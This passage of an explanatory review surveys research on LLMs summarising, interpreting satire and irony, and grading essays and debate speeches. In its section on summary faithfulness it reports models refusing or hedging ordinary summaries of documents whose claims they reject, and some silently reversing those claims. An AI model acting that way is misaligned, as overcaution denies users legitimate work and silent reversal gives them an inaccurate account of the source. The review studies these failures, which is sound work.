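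When Claude was asked to reason first, its faithfulness fell sharply on both kinds of document, to 42.4% for accepted claims and 10.3% for rejected ones, which is the only reason the gap between them barely changed. On contested topics, its faithfulness to rejected claims fell from 98.4% to 30.7%. This drop is the most worrying result in the study for anyone using a model to extract an essay's argument, because asking a model to reason first is common advice.

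Disagreement can't explain that fall, because Claude was faithful to only about a third of the contested documents whose claims it accepts, almost the same rate as for the claims it rejects. It faithfully reported only about 9% of true statements of fact and mathematics.

More likely, reasoning made Claude suspicious of the documents themselves. It recast 31% of the documents with accepted claims as fictional, satirical or hypothetical. A report that several institutions have jointly confirmed that the Earth orbits the Sun reads like a parody. In one reasoning trace, Claude noted that a document on nuclear energy followed a generic template and gave no data, and its summary then called the study "purportedly large-scale". Claude was right to be suspicious, because the researchers had made the study up, but its summary still failed the task. An essay by a named writer who openly argues for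 an opinion gives a model less cause for such suspicion.

A 400-token limit on responses, roughly 300 words, may also have lowered Claude's score. Zahraei and colleagues applied it to the reasoning and the summary combined, so some responses may have reached the limit before the summary was complete.

Reasoning first had the opposite effect on real text, where it made all seven models tested more faithful. The models, including the slightly older Claude Sonnet 4.5, summarised 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation. On average, they were unfaithful to 40.9% of the posts when asked directly and 30.5% when asked to reason first. The most common failure was hedging, and only two of the 4,592 summaries were silent reversals. The posts average 38 words and have no matching versions with accepted claims, so some of the hedging may be how models summarise any informal post. Still, an essay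 is closer to these posts than to an institutional report in that a person wrote it to express a view.

### Refusals and silent reversals

Some models "silently override" their task, in the words of the study's subtitle, much more often than others. When asked directly, Claude refused to summarise 19.4% of the documents with rejected claims and added a visible correction to 23.4% of those on facts and mathematics. Refusals and visible corrections together account for about three quarters of its failures. On misinformation and stereotypes, it refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time. GPT-4o reversed the claim in 14.5% of the same documents, and Tulu 3 70B, after preference training, did so in nearly half.

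Some of the refusals may be what the developers intended. A document saying that infants should sleep on their stomachs could lead to a baby's death if a parent took the summary as advice. A summary of a document saying that a major study found an ethnic group to be lazy could be posted unchanged as propaganda. Claude's results fit the second case better, since it was faithful to most of the health and science misinformation but only a quarter of the stereotypes. Zahraei and colleagues accept part of this objection, saying that a model should be faithful when the user asks what a source says but intervene when the user asks what to do.

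Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules give refusal only limited support. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith rank avoiding harm above being helpful, but also reject help that is "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt". Summarising is a way of transforming text, and according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI's 2025 rules let a model transform restricted material that a user has supplied, such as hazardous information, even where the model could not produce that material itself.

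No such defence applies when a model reverses a document's claim without saying so. One test document claimed that people with mental illness are inherently dangerous. In GPT-4o's summary, a major research collaboration had found "no empirical evidence" for this. The summary is closer to the truth about mental illness, but it misrepresents a prejudiced document as a reassuring one. Someone relying on summaries to find and rebut such documents would miss it.

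### Adding a visible disclaimer

A separate disclaimer would serve both aims. For the infant document, the model could write that the study recommends sleeping on the stomach, then note that this raises the risk of sudden death. This also fits a passage of the constitution, quoted in thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, under which Claude should make clear any way in which it is not fully helping and act as a "transparent conscientious objector".

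Gemma 3 27B added a disclaimer for 24.4% of the documents containing misinformation and stereotypes, even though the prompt asked for a single sentence. That limit may partly explain the low rate among other models, since a disclaimer usually needs a second sentence.

Telling a model to report only what a document states can make its summaries less faithful. Zahraei and colleagues gave models this instruction and told them to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement. GPT-4o's faithfulness to claims it rejected rose from 78.6% to 96.1% and DeepSeek-V3's from 83.2% to 97.0%, but Claude reached only 75.5% and Gemma 3 12B fell from 86.7% to 80.1%. Gemma had been reporting many stereotypes with a disclaimer, which the instruction prohibited, and its faithfulness on those documents dropped from 86.9% to 60.6%.

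Asking for the document's own words works better for most models. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflict with a model's knowledge hurt performance on every task except those that required no knowledge, and copying out a conclusion seems to require none. When Zahraei and colleagues asked for the conclusion exactly as the document stated it, the gap was at most 12.1 points for every model except Claude, whose gap widened to 45.4. The method also works only if the essay states its thesis.

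Disclaimers also have drawbacks. Someone can copy the summary without the warning, which is a reason to keep refusing in the most dangerous cases. A disclaimer can also bias the grade, because an LLM judge that reads "experts reject this" before the argument may mark the argument down without examining its premises. A system that extracts an argument and then grades it could avoid this by asking for the thesis as written, with any disagreement on a separate line, and passing only the thesis and reasons to the grader. Zahraei and colleagues didn't test such a prompt.

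## Recovering what the author means in satire and irony

Asking a model to quote an essay's thesis fails when the writer doesn't mean what the essay says. The best-known case is Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729). Its narrator describes the beggars of Ireland, then proposes that poor families sell their young children to the rich as food. He suggests ways of cooking them, calculates the financial benefits, and presents his points in the order that the rhetoric textbooks of his day recommended.

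Swift did not want anyone to eat children. On one common reading, his own argument runs almost opposite to his narrator's:

| | The narrator's argument | Swift's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The Irish poor should sell their children to the rich as food | The rich should stop treating the poor as goods and should adopt real reforms |
| Premise | Poor families cannot support their children | Poor families cannot support their children, and landlords share the blame |
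| Premise | The sales would bring in money, as the calculations show | Valuing people only by what they cost and fetch leads to a conclusion that nobody could accept |
| Premise | A one-year-old is "a most delicious nourishing and wholesome food" | None |
| Other remedies | Nobody should mention them until someone sincerely tries them | Tax absentee landlords, buy Irish goods, show tenants some mercy |

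A program that extracted the narrator's argument from Swift's "A Modest Proposal" could interpret every sentence correctly and still misreport what Swift meant. It would be misled most by the passage near the end where the narrator lists several sensible reforms and says "let no man talk to me" of them. A program using the labels for student essays would record these reforms as claims that the writer attacks, although Swift wanted them.

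The mistake would also affect the grade. On this reading, Swift's argument is a *reductio ad absurdum*, which discredits an assumption by showing that it leads to an unacceptable conclusion. The more monstrous the narrator's conclusion, the stronger Swift's case against the assumption, but a grader who had only the narrator's column would mark the essay down for it.

Critics disagree about the target of Swift's "A Modest Proposal". They have variously identified it as the settlers who neglected their duties, the Irish Parliament's taxes, the economic maxim that people are the riches of a nation, or the fashion for schemes that promised to cure poverty with a single measure. An answer key would have to accept several of these readings, but not the narrator's literal argument.

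The essay is also a poor test because it is famous. Models were almost certainly trained on it and on much commentary about it, so a correct answer may come from memory. A fair test needs satire that has no published commentary.

### The narrator and the implied author

The literary scholar Wayne Booth introduced the distinction behind the two columns in 1961. The narrator is the voice that speaks in a text. The implied author is the picture of the writer that readers form from the whole work, including the values it seems to rest on. According to *Implied Author* (2013), a reference article, the implied author has no voice in the work and readers can only infer one from its evidence. Booth called a narrator unreliable if their words or actions go against the work's values. Swift's narrator puts a price on a child without distress, but the essay begins with starving beggars, so readers infer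 an author who is appalled by the narrator.

The implied author may differ from the real one. Swift, for example, was often hostile to the Irish poor in his other writings. The concept is convenient for isolating an argument because an extractor can work from the essay without knowing the writer's private opinions. But *Implied Author* acknowledges that neither Booth nor his followers have shown how to identify the implied author of a particular text, and that different readers construct different ones.

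Booth came closer to a method in his 1974 book *A Rhetoric of Irony*. The University of Waterloo's *Wayne C. Booth. A Rhetoric of Irony, (1974)*, a summary of the book, lists four steps by which a reader reconstructs an ironic meaning. They work well on "a splendid plan" in the library passage:

1. Reject the literal meaning because it clashes with something else. The writer praises Sunday closing but also says that Sunday is when people come.
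2. Try other explanations. The writer might be confused, or might be joking.
3. Decide what the writer believes. Someone who asks the council to choose another day doesn't think the plan is splendid.
4. Choose a meaning that fits those beliefs. The plan is a bad one.

In the library passage, most of the evidence for what the author means comes from the plain sentences around the joke. Swift's narrator keeps up his pose to the end, so readers have to reject most of what he recommends and rely more on what they know from outside the text. Booth thought Swift meant all his readers to be fooled for a while and then to catch on. An extractor that processes an essay one passage at a time might never detect the irony.

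### Explaining satirical news

In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) turned Booth's distinction into instructions for a language model. They collected 500 articles from each of two satirical news sites, The Betoota Advocate (Australian) and The Onion (American). For each article, the model had to name what they call the satire target (the real event, person or phenomenon behind the joke) and explain how the satire works. It could search the web before answering.

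A plain prompt asked for a straightforward explanation. The narrator prompt described unreliable narrators and asked for four things:

1. The type of narrator, and why it fits. A naif is blind to what is wrong, a clown treats failure as normal or even good, a pícaro treats selfish cunning as reasonable, and a madman is wildly emotional about something trivial.
2. What the narrator presents on the surface.
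3. What the implied author believes.
4. How the gap between the two creates the satire.

The middle two steps would produce the two columns of the table if applied to Swift. Gupta and colleagues ran four small open models from 2024 on articles from both sites. They also ran two OpenAI models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 Betoota articles. Gemini 3 Flash then scored the answers from 1 to 5.

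| Model | Prompt | Satire target | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | Plain | 1.68–2.28 | 1.86–2.91 |
| Four small open models | Narrator | 1.93–2.33 | 2.38–3.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Plain | 4.08 | 4.91 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Narrator | 4.14 | 5.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Plain | 4.48 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Narrator | 4.54 | 5.00 |

The small models often treated the articles' invented events as fact. One Onion article describes a man who reaches the bottom of an ice cream carton just as he is hitting his stride. A small model gave the man and his carton as the target of the satire, but according to the judge, the target was the habit of describing overeating in the language of sport. About half of the answers on satire targets received the lowest score, many of them for this kind of mistake.

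The small models' scores also fell as the task required more inference. With the narrator prompt, they averaged between 3.37 and 4.53 for the narrator's surface account, between 2.49 and 3.87 for the implied author's belief, and between 2.27 and 3.77 for the gap between the two. Both GPT-5.6 models scored at least 4.94 on all three.

A model can score high for explanation without recognizing the satire. One Betoota headline called Canada, which usually wins plenty of medals at the Winter Olympics, a struggling "minnow nation" that had surprised everyone with a gold. The model took the underdog claim literally and wrote that the author admired the athlete's true talent. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for explanation but only 1 for the target. This problem casts less doubt on the GPT-5.6 models' results because they scored well on both measures.

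Booth's theory seems to have contributed little to the improvement. When Gupta and colleagues gave the small models the same four steps in plain language, with no mention of narrators or implied authors, explanations scored higher than with the narrator prompt in seven of eight comparisons. The plain-language version also produced the longest answers, and the judge may have given them higher scores for their length. Having to state the surface meaning and the intended meaning separately is probably what helped. Separating the two is useful for essays too, because a user can check each part.

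Asking for the narrator type was less useful because the label depended more on the model than on the article. Llama 3.1 8B labeled most narrators on both sites as naifs, while Mistral 7B labeled most of them as madmen.

Gupta and colleagues compared the judge's scores with those of three human raters on 50 of Llama's answers. The judge's correlation with the raters' average was 0.68 for both targets and explanations. But the raters were the researchers themselves, and they agreed well only about targets. The reliability of their average score, where 1 is fully reliable, was 0.78 for targets, 0.36 for explanations and −0.11 for the surface account. The judge also had no reference answers, so it couldn't fully check claims about local or recent events. The GPT-5.6 results are strong evidence that these models understand much more satire than the small ones do, but they only weakly support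 the claim that their explanations are almost perfect.

The larger limitation for argument extraction is that both prompts told the model it was reading satire. People who paste an essay into a chatbot and ask for its thesis usually give no such hint. The experiment therefore tests Booth's later steps but not the decision to reject the literal meaning. The articles are also news parodies, whose absurd headlines reveal the satire early, and few of them develop an argument over several pages.

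Filtering out exaggeration before looking for the argument may make models worse at interpreting satire. In a side experiment, Gupta and colleagues had one model label each sentence as real or exaggerated before another explained the article. Scores for identifying the satire's target fell in 14 of 16 comparisons. They suggest that models avoided sentences labeled "exaggerated" even when those sentences referred to real events. The same filter could lead a model to misread Swift, who put the reforms he actually wanted into a sentence dismissing them.

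### Telling irony from a lie

A model can also find irony that isn't there, as when Zahraei and colleagues' models recast sincere documents as satire. In *Decision Biases and Intent-Irony Decoupling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Sun and Guan (2026) found that ten model versions from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, made this mistake more often than people did.

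The study used ten very short stories, each in 14 versions. In one story, Amy and Cathy sing in an opera. They often go off key, and some of the audience whisper and chuckle. Afterwards Amy tells Cathy, "Tonight we gave a superb performance." The models and 300 Chinese speakers read the stories in Chinese and answered five questions about each:

| Question | People correct | Models correct |
|---|---|---|
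| Is the remark ironic? | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| Does the speaker believe it went well? | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Does the speaker want the listener to think so? | 73.2% | 83.6% |
| Will the listener think so? | 76.2% | 82.3% |
| Does the speaker expect the listener to think so? | 76.0% | 84.1% |

Models did better than people on every question except the one about irony. Guo and colleagues used signal detection theory to find out why. It separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes:

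sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

bias = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

The hit rate is the share of ironic remarks that someone calls ironic, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-ironic remarks that they call ironic. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A negative bias means a tendency to call remarks ironic.

People had a sensitivity of 1.42 and a bias of −0.41, which implies that they caught about 87% of the ironic remarks and called about 38% of the others ironic. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher sensitivity, 2.07, but the models' biases ranged from −1.33 to −1.65. At those biases, Gemini would have caught more than 99% of the ironic remarks but also called between 62% and 73% of the others ironic. So it could tell the two apart better than people could, but it called remarks ironic on very little evidence.

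Guo and colleagues showed the same tendency by making Cathy's performance gradually worse. Even when it went smoothly and the applause was polite, models gave Amy's remark an average irony rating of 0.38 out of 1. Once Cathy went off key in a single solo, their rating jumped to at least 0.93 and stayed there. People's ratings rose steadily and reached 0.85 only when the audience was laughing and booing.

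In another version, Amy's remark is a lie instead of irony. The performance is just as bad and she uses the same words, but now she is reporting to a strict director who may dismiss singers for mistakes, and she doesn't want to be blamed. Her remark is still false, but she wants the director to believe it.

The models' ratings reflected Amy's intent. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings of how far she wanted to be believed rose from 0.14 to 0.91, while people's rose from 0.25 to 0.75. But the models still tended to rate the remark as ironic. In the study's statistical analysis, the lie lowered people's irony ratings by 2.21 units and the models' by only about 0.83.

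Guo and colleagues conclude that the models rely on a conflict between the words and the situation, and fail to use what they have inferred about the speaker's intention. Irony and lies both involve such a conflict, so it can't distinguish them. Loose usage of "ironic" probably doesn't explain the whole gap between models and people. A singer praising a disastrous show is ironic in a looser sense, whatever her motive, but people had the same question and lowered their ratings much more. The ratings can't establish the broader conclusion that models only simulate an understanding of irony, because a badly placed threshold would account for many of the errors.

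An essayist who sincerely defends a strange claim, or gets the facts wrong, creates the same kind of conflict. A model that relied on it could mistake a sincere essay for satire and report the opposite of its thesis. Asking whether the writer wants readers to believe the claim might work better than asking whether the essay is ironic, since models were more accurate about intentions, but nobody has tested this on essays. Reasoning may not help much, because the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 showed much the same pattern as the ordinary one.

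These stories resemble the library writer's "splendid plan" more than they resemble Swift. In each, a single remark clashes with a plainly described event, and Guo and colleagues note that this may not capture deadpan irony. Swift's narrator is deadpan, and the text has no neutral account to contradict him.

### Judging whether a narrator is reliable

Detecting a narrator who misreads events is closer to what Swift's readers have to do, and models did it poorly in the one study of this task. In *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models*, Brei, Henry and colleagues (2025) collected 817 first-person texts from fiction, blogs, Reddit and hotel reviews. Following Booth, they excluded deliberate liars and looked for narrators who mislead unintentionally. Annotators who had studied English literature labelled three kinds of unreliability, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from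 0.71 to 0.75.

| Sign of unreliability | Number of categories | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal habits such as hedging, digressing or admitting a poor memory | 2 | 0.64 |
| A contradiction by another character, or past unreliability that the narrator shows no sign of having outgrown | 3 | 0.36 |
| A resemblance to a naif, madman, pícaro or clown | 5 | 0.31 |

The F1 figures are averages across the categories, and tasks with more categories leave more room for error, so the drop in scores down the table exaggerates the difference in difficulty. Even so, the scores are low for labels that people largely agreed on. The six models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and most were small. The largest open model, Llama 3.3 70B, did best on two of the three tasks when given one example. OpenAI's small reasoning model, o3-mini, scored no more than 0.17 on the last task.

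Models did best on the task that is least useful for essays. Brei and colleagues count phrases such as "I think" and statements that veer off topic as signs of unreliability, but sincere essayists use both all the time. Readers see through Swift's narrator mainly because he is blind to the horror of his own plan. That blindness makes him a naif by Brei and colleagues' definition, and recognising naifs was part of the hardest task. Newer models seem much better at this. For at least 95% of articles, Gupta and colleagues' judge accepted the narrator types that the GPT-5.6 models gave, though it had no human labels to compare them with.

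### Irony that lasts for a whole essay

No one appears to have published a test of whether a language model can recover the argument of an essay that stays ironic for several pages. Brei and colleagues' longest text has 1,050 tokens, or roughly 800 words, and most are much shorter. In *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning*, Yi, Xia and Long (2025) describe six widely used irony collections, all from social media or online debates. The average text length in these collections ranges from about 14 to 65, presumably in words.

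Models that do well on one of these collections don't reliably do well on the others, let alone on essays. Yi and colleagues trained three older language models to detect irony in each collection. The models scored between 0.60 and 0.80 when the training and test texts came from the same collection, but as low as 0.30 when they came from different ones. The type of irony also matters. In *Understanding ironic utterances*, Wen and Tian (2025) report that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, made no mistakes on situational irony, where events turn out contrary to what was expected. It had much more trouble with verbal irony, the kind Swift's essay depends on, where a speaker means something other than the literal words.

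The closest work on long texts by a satirist is *Automatic Thematic Indexing of Large Literary Corpora*, in which Arana-Catania, Pink and Roe (2026) trained models to assign subject headings to pages from two multi-volume works by Voltaire. The best model reached an F1 of 0.67 against a professional index, and some headings that didn't match the index were still reasonable. But a subject heading doesn't record what the author thinks of the subject. An indexer could correctly list a page of *A Modest Proposal* under "poverty" and "children" without noticing that Swift is being ironic.

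Length could make sustained irony either easier or harder to recognise. A longer essay has room for more clues that the author doesn't mean the text literally, and Swift's list of reforms near the end is a strong clue. But it also contains more sentences that support the literal reading, and a summary made along the way may omit the reforms while keeping literal details such as the recipes.

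## How model grades of debate speeches compare with human grades

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared models' grades with people's grades on debate speeches about as long as a newspaper opinion column.

The comparison used 631 opening speeches, averaging 614 words, on 76 topics such as "We should increase fuel tax". IBM had collected the speeches to evaluate Project Debater, a system it built to debate people. Expert debaters gave 152 of them, and automatic systems from 2020 or earlier produced the other 479.

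Fifteen crowd workers rated each speech without knowing its source. They imagined themselves in the audience of a debate and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that "This speech is a good opening speech for supporting the topic." Sternlicht and colleagues then gave 23 models from 2024 and 2025 nearly the same instructions.

The raters often disagreed with one another. Their kappa was only 0.24, even though IBM had used deliberately bad speeches to screen out careless raters.

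### Two measures of agreement

The first measure is a swap test, which works in four steps:

1. Find pairs of people who rated at least 50 of the same speeches.
2. Calculate the kappa for each pair and average the results.
3. Replace one person in each pair with the model and recalculate, then do the same for the other person.
4. Compare the model's average with the human average.

If the averages are equal, the model agrees with a person as well as another person does. Sternlicht and colleagues used weighted kappa, which treats a three-point gap between scores as a worse disagreement than a one-point gap. The most common version squares the gaps:

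weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap / average squared gap expected by chance)

The chance figure comes from pairing every score by one rater with every score by the other.

The second measure is a rank correlation between the model's scores and the average of the 15 human scores. It is a form of Kendall's tau, the statistic used in the section on summaries to compare the order of sentences. Here it shows whether the model's scores and the human average put pairs of speeches in the same order.

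A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In this invented example, a person and two models score three speeches:

| | Person | Strict model | Lenient model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech A | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Speech B | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Speech C | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Rank correlation with the person | | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Weighted kappa with the person | | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The strict model ranks the speeches perfectly but scores each one two points too low. Its average squared gap is 4, compared with 5.33 expected by chance, so its kappa is 1 − 4/5.33 = 0.25. The lenient model gets the best speech wrong but has twice the kappa. The strict model would be better for picking the best of several essays, but it would give every writer a lower grade than readers would.

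Kappa and rank correlation also gave different results on the real speeches. Llama 3.1 8B had a higher kappa than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B but a lower rank correlation (0.40 compared with 0.59). On a different task, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found that 36 of 54 model judges correlated strongly with human scores, but only 27 also passed a test based on kappa.

### Which models matched people

Several models matched the human pairs on the swap test, and Qwen-2.5 72B agreed with people more closely than they agreed with each other. This is less impressive than it sounds, because each person's score combines a judgement that most raters share with a good deal of personal taste. A model that captured only the shared judgement would agree with individuals more closely than they agree with each other. If we treat the raters' agreement of 0.24 with each other as a correlation, a model that predicted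 average opinion perfectly would correlate with each individual at √0.24, or about 0.49.

The rank correlation is more informative, because averaging 15 people removes much of the personal taste and the measure covers every speech. These are some of the results:

| Model | Rank correlation with the average human score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.64 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 0.62 |
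| GPT-4o-mini | 0.62 |
| o3-mini | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 |
| o3 | 0.53 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 0.53 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.38 |

Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did consistently worse, partly because some often failed to return a readable score. Asking for a sentence or two of justification before the score helped most of the larger models slightly. Combining the 15 best model judges gave a correlation of 0.66 with human grades, no better than GPT-4.1 alone, so the models probably differ from the human graders in similar ways.

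o3's low agreement with the human grades is surprising, because it was one of the leading reasoning models of 2025 but did worse than the small GPT-4o-mini. Reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause, since the reasoning models o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both did better. Sternlicht and colleagues don't explain the result. Perhaps o3's grades depended more on logic than the crowd's did, which would make its lower agreement a strength. Or o3 may just be poor at grading speeches. Agreement scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

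### Fluent speeches with weak arguments

Some of the automatic speeches came from GPT-2, a 2019 language model that IBM had trained further on debate speeches. They sound like a debater talking, but the reasoning is poor. One says that a fuel tax would be unfair to poorer people and then recommends one, to apply "if the cost of fuel exceeds the cost of fuel". Other automatic speeches string together arguments that people had written separately, so the individual points may be good but nothing connects them.

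Strong model judges ranked the sources much as the crowd did, but they gave the artificial speeches much lower grades. Qwen-2.5 72B gave the expert debaters an average of about 4, the same as the crowd. It gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points below the crowd's average. The gap was smaller for speeches made from human-written arguments.

If the fuel tax speech is typical, the crowd was too generous and the model's lower grades were right. The smaller gap for the stitched-together speeches also suggests that the model gave credit for good arguments even when they were badly joined. But the sources differ in too many ways to be sure of this, since GPT-2's speeches are also repetitive and hard to follow. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong judges may exaggerate the difference between good and bad speeches, and note that averaging 15 people's grades can hide individuals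 who were just as strict.

### GPT-4.1 against expert debaters

Sternlicht and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, two for each topic, and asked five of the best judges to grade them: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen-2.5 32B, o3-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. All five rated GPT-4.1's speeches higher on average than the expert debaters' speeches.

No human ratings of the GPT-4.1 speeches exist, so we don't know whether people would agree with the model judges. The judges agreed with human raters on speeches from 2020 or earlier, but that agreement may not carry over to GPT-4.1's much more polished prose. However, the judges gave the older automatic speeches low grades, so they don't simply prefer machine-written text.

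The comparison was also unfair to the debaters. Their speeches were transcripts of live performances, while GPT-4.1 produced written text with paragraphs, an opening, three arguments and a summary. In Sternlicht and colleagues' analysis of the judges' explanations, GPT-4.1's speeches ranked as the clearest and most coherent. They acknowledge that a bias towards style may have raised the scores, which would fit the preference for model-written essays that Kim and colleagues found. Human ratings of both sets, with the transcripts tidied but their arguments unchanged, would help to show whether it did.

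### Persuasive speeches and sound arguments

Agreement with these raters is also limited as evidence in a more basic way, because nobody asked them whether a speech's premises were true or supported its conclusion. They judged whether it was a good opening speech, and a speech can be good because it is clear, confident or moving. They also rated whether most of the arguments supported the topic, but a fallacy can support a topic too. In Wachsmuth and colleagues' taxonomy, the raters' scores probably reflect effectiveness more than cogency. Even perfect agreement would show only that a model grades speeches as these raters do, which includes giving high scores to speeches whose bad arguments persuaded them.

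Raters' taste does overlap with sound reasoning. The crowd scored expert debaters higher than it scored the automatic systems, and in a manual check of 20 speeches, the high-scoring ones were coherent and on topic, while the low-scoring ones were repetitive, off topic or not arguments at all. So a judge that agrees with the crowd can probably tell a competent speech from a very bad one. But someone grading an essay usually needs to know whether a competent, attractive essay rests on a bad inference, and the speech scores don't measure that.

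*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared persuasiveness with a more formal standard. Thirteen computer science students and three models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in three set-ups) took part in 192 debates on British politics. More than 3,000 crowd workers compared excerpts and chose the more persuasive debater. Separately, a rule-based system decided who won each debate. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own.

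The crowd ranked all nine model set-ups above all 13 students. Under the formal rules, students took five of the top ten places, including first. The crowd had ranked the first-place student only 15th. The two rankings put 88 of the 231 pairs of debaters in opposite orders.

The formal ranking, which Robinson and colleagues call "logical", is a doubtful measure of logic. The models themselves decided when they had lost, so a debater with bad arguments could avoid defeat by refusing to concede, and admitting a mistake meant losing. The students may simply have been less willing to concede. The results show that being persuasive and holding on to a position are different skills. Finding out whether the persuasive debaters reasoned badly would require examining their arguments.

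Model grades also reflect biases that have little to do with reasoning. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues found in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* that model judges gave higher scores to a bare assertion they had learned to accept than to a well-made argument against it, even when told to judge only the rhetoric. If a crowd of human graders held the same belief, this bias would increase the model's agreement with them.

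Using several models as judges doesn't eliminate the differences between model and human grades. In a contest on judging debate responses, *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) found that leading models agreed strongly with one another. Their shared verdicts differed most from the official results on quality, which covers factual accuracy and support from evidence. The paper concludes that judges can agree that a response seems convincing even when the evidence doesn't support the response.

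### Grading student essays in 2026

The best recent models may now agree with human graders about as well as the graders agree with one another, at least on school essays. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) tested 18 open models on 1,000 argumentative essays by American students aged roughly 11 to 16. The models used the official 1-to-6 marking guide and saw no example essays. Four Claude models graded the first 50 essays. The figures below are quadratic weighted kappas, a measure of agreement that weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the grades. Testing organisations typically require at least 0.70.

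| Grader | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|
| Weakest open model (gpt-oss-20b) | 0.27 |
| Median open model | 0.48 |
| Best open model (GLM-5.2) | 0.60 |
| Essay length alone, adjusted using 100 human-graded essays | 0.69 |
| A second human grader | 0.745 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, on 50 essays | 0.748 |
| Three best open models plus length, adjusted using 100 human-graded essays | 0.76 |

The sample was only 50 essays, so the true figure for Claude Fable 5.1 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.85. Agreement also varies widely between studies, from 0.00 to 0.97 in a review of 65 studies cited by Rangel and Davalos. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) reports that agreement is specific to the model, the prompt and the institution.

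The open models mostly failed by giving too many middling scores. Essays that people scored 6 received an average of 4.00, and essays that people scored 1 received 2.15. Sternlicht and colleagues saw the reverse with debate speeches, where strong model judges exaggerated the difference between good and bad ones. The open models weren't consistently strict, since 12 of the 18 scored below the human graders on average and the others scored at or above them.

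A small number of human grades can correct much of this. Rangel and Davalos used 100 graded essays to work out how to predict human scores from the models' scores and the essay's length. All three models gave one 610-word essay a 3, and the correction raised the score to 4, closer to the human score of 5.

A program that only counts words agreed with human graders better than any open model did, and it nearly reached the official threshold. Reaching that threshold is therefore poor evidence that a model understands an argument. The graders weren't necessarily wrong to favour longer essays, which often do develop their points more fully. Rangel and Davalos suggest that models which give less weight to length may follow the marking guide more closely, even though this lowers their agreement with the graders. They recommend reporting the word-count result alongside any model's score.

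A better test would ask people about logic directly. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* comes closest to this, because its paired comparisons treat logic separately from rhetoric. The best of its 12 open models, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, agreed with crowd workers at a kappa of 0.493. Only one person judged each pair, so it is unclear how well two people would have agreed or whether 0.493 is close to the best possible. A persuasive style could also have influenced the workers' judgements of logic.

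Some failures are visible without human grades. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), 20 model set-ups decided real legal disputes that had divided appeal judges. Each read one argument for each side, both written by other models. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the verdict in 11% to 58% of trials. For the large Claude, Gemini and GPT models, the range was 11% to 18%. The order has no bearing on who is right, so something other than the quality of the arguments affected the verdicts in those trials.

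The same study tested whether better legal content helped an argument win. It gave one copy of a model the expert legal arguments from the real case and had it argue against another copy that knew only the facts and the legal question. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, but usually by a small margin. The judges therefore responded to the substance of the arguments to some extent.

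## Whether padding and persuasive language raise the grade

Human graders may be right to favour longer school essays, and so may a model, because giving three good reasons takes more words than giving one. Verbosity bias is only the part of a preference for length that the content doesn't justify. Measuring it requires a paired test that varies an essay's length while keeping its content the same.

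Earlier research suggests that LLM judges reward both length and content. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), GPT-4 tended to favour the longer of two answers of comparable quality, but a 2024 analysis argued that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, as judges of chatbot answers. For each judge, it correlated the difference in length between answers with the verdict. Every correlation was below 0.011, and the paper concluded that verbosity bias is now small. However, a correlation with length can't separate the effect of padding from the effect of useful content that also makes an answer longer.

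But a correlation near zero can hide a bias. Suppose the longer answer is better in 40 of 100 pairs and worse in the other 60. An unbiased judge would choose the longer answer 40 times. A judge that chose it 50 times would choose it ten times too often, yet its verdicts would show no correlation with length.

### Padding an answer and cutting one short

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tried to hold the content fixed. The experiments ran between April and June 2025 and used five models as judges. Each judge received a question and two answers, and either chose the better one or declared a tie.

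The first test adds filler. For 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an answer and then an expanded version that was supposed to contain no new facts. The originals averaged 64 words and the expanded versions 178. Here is an invented pair about the library:

> Mill Road should stay open on Sundays, because it has more visitors then than on any other two days combined.

> When a library decides which day to close, it is important to think about visitors. Mill Road should stay open on Sundays, because it has more visitors then than on any other two days combined. This means that Sunday is a day on which many people visit, and visitors matter to a library.

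The measure is:

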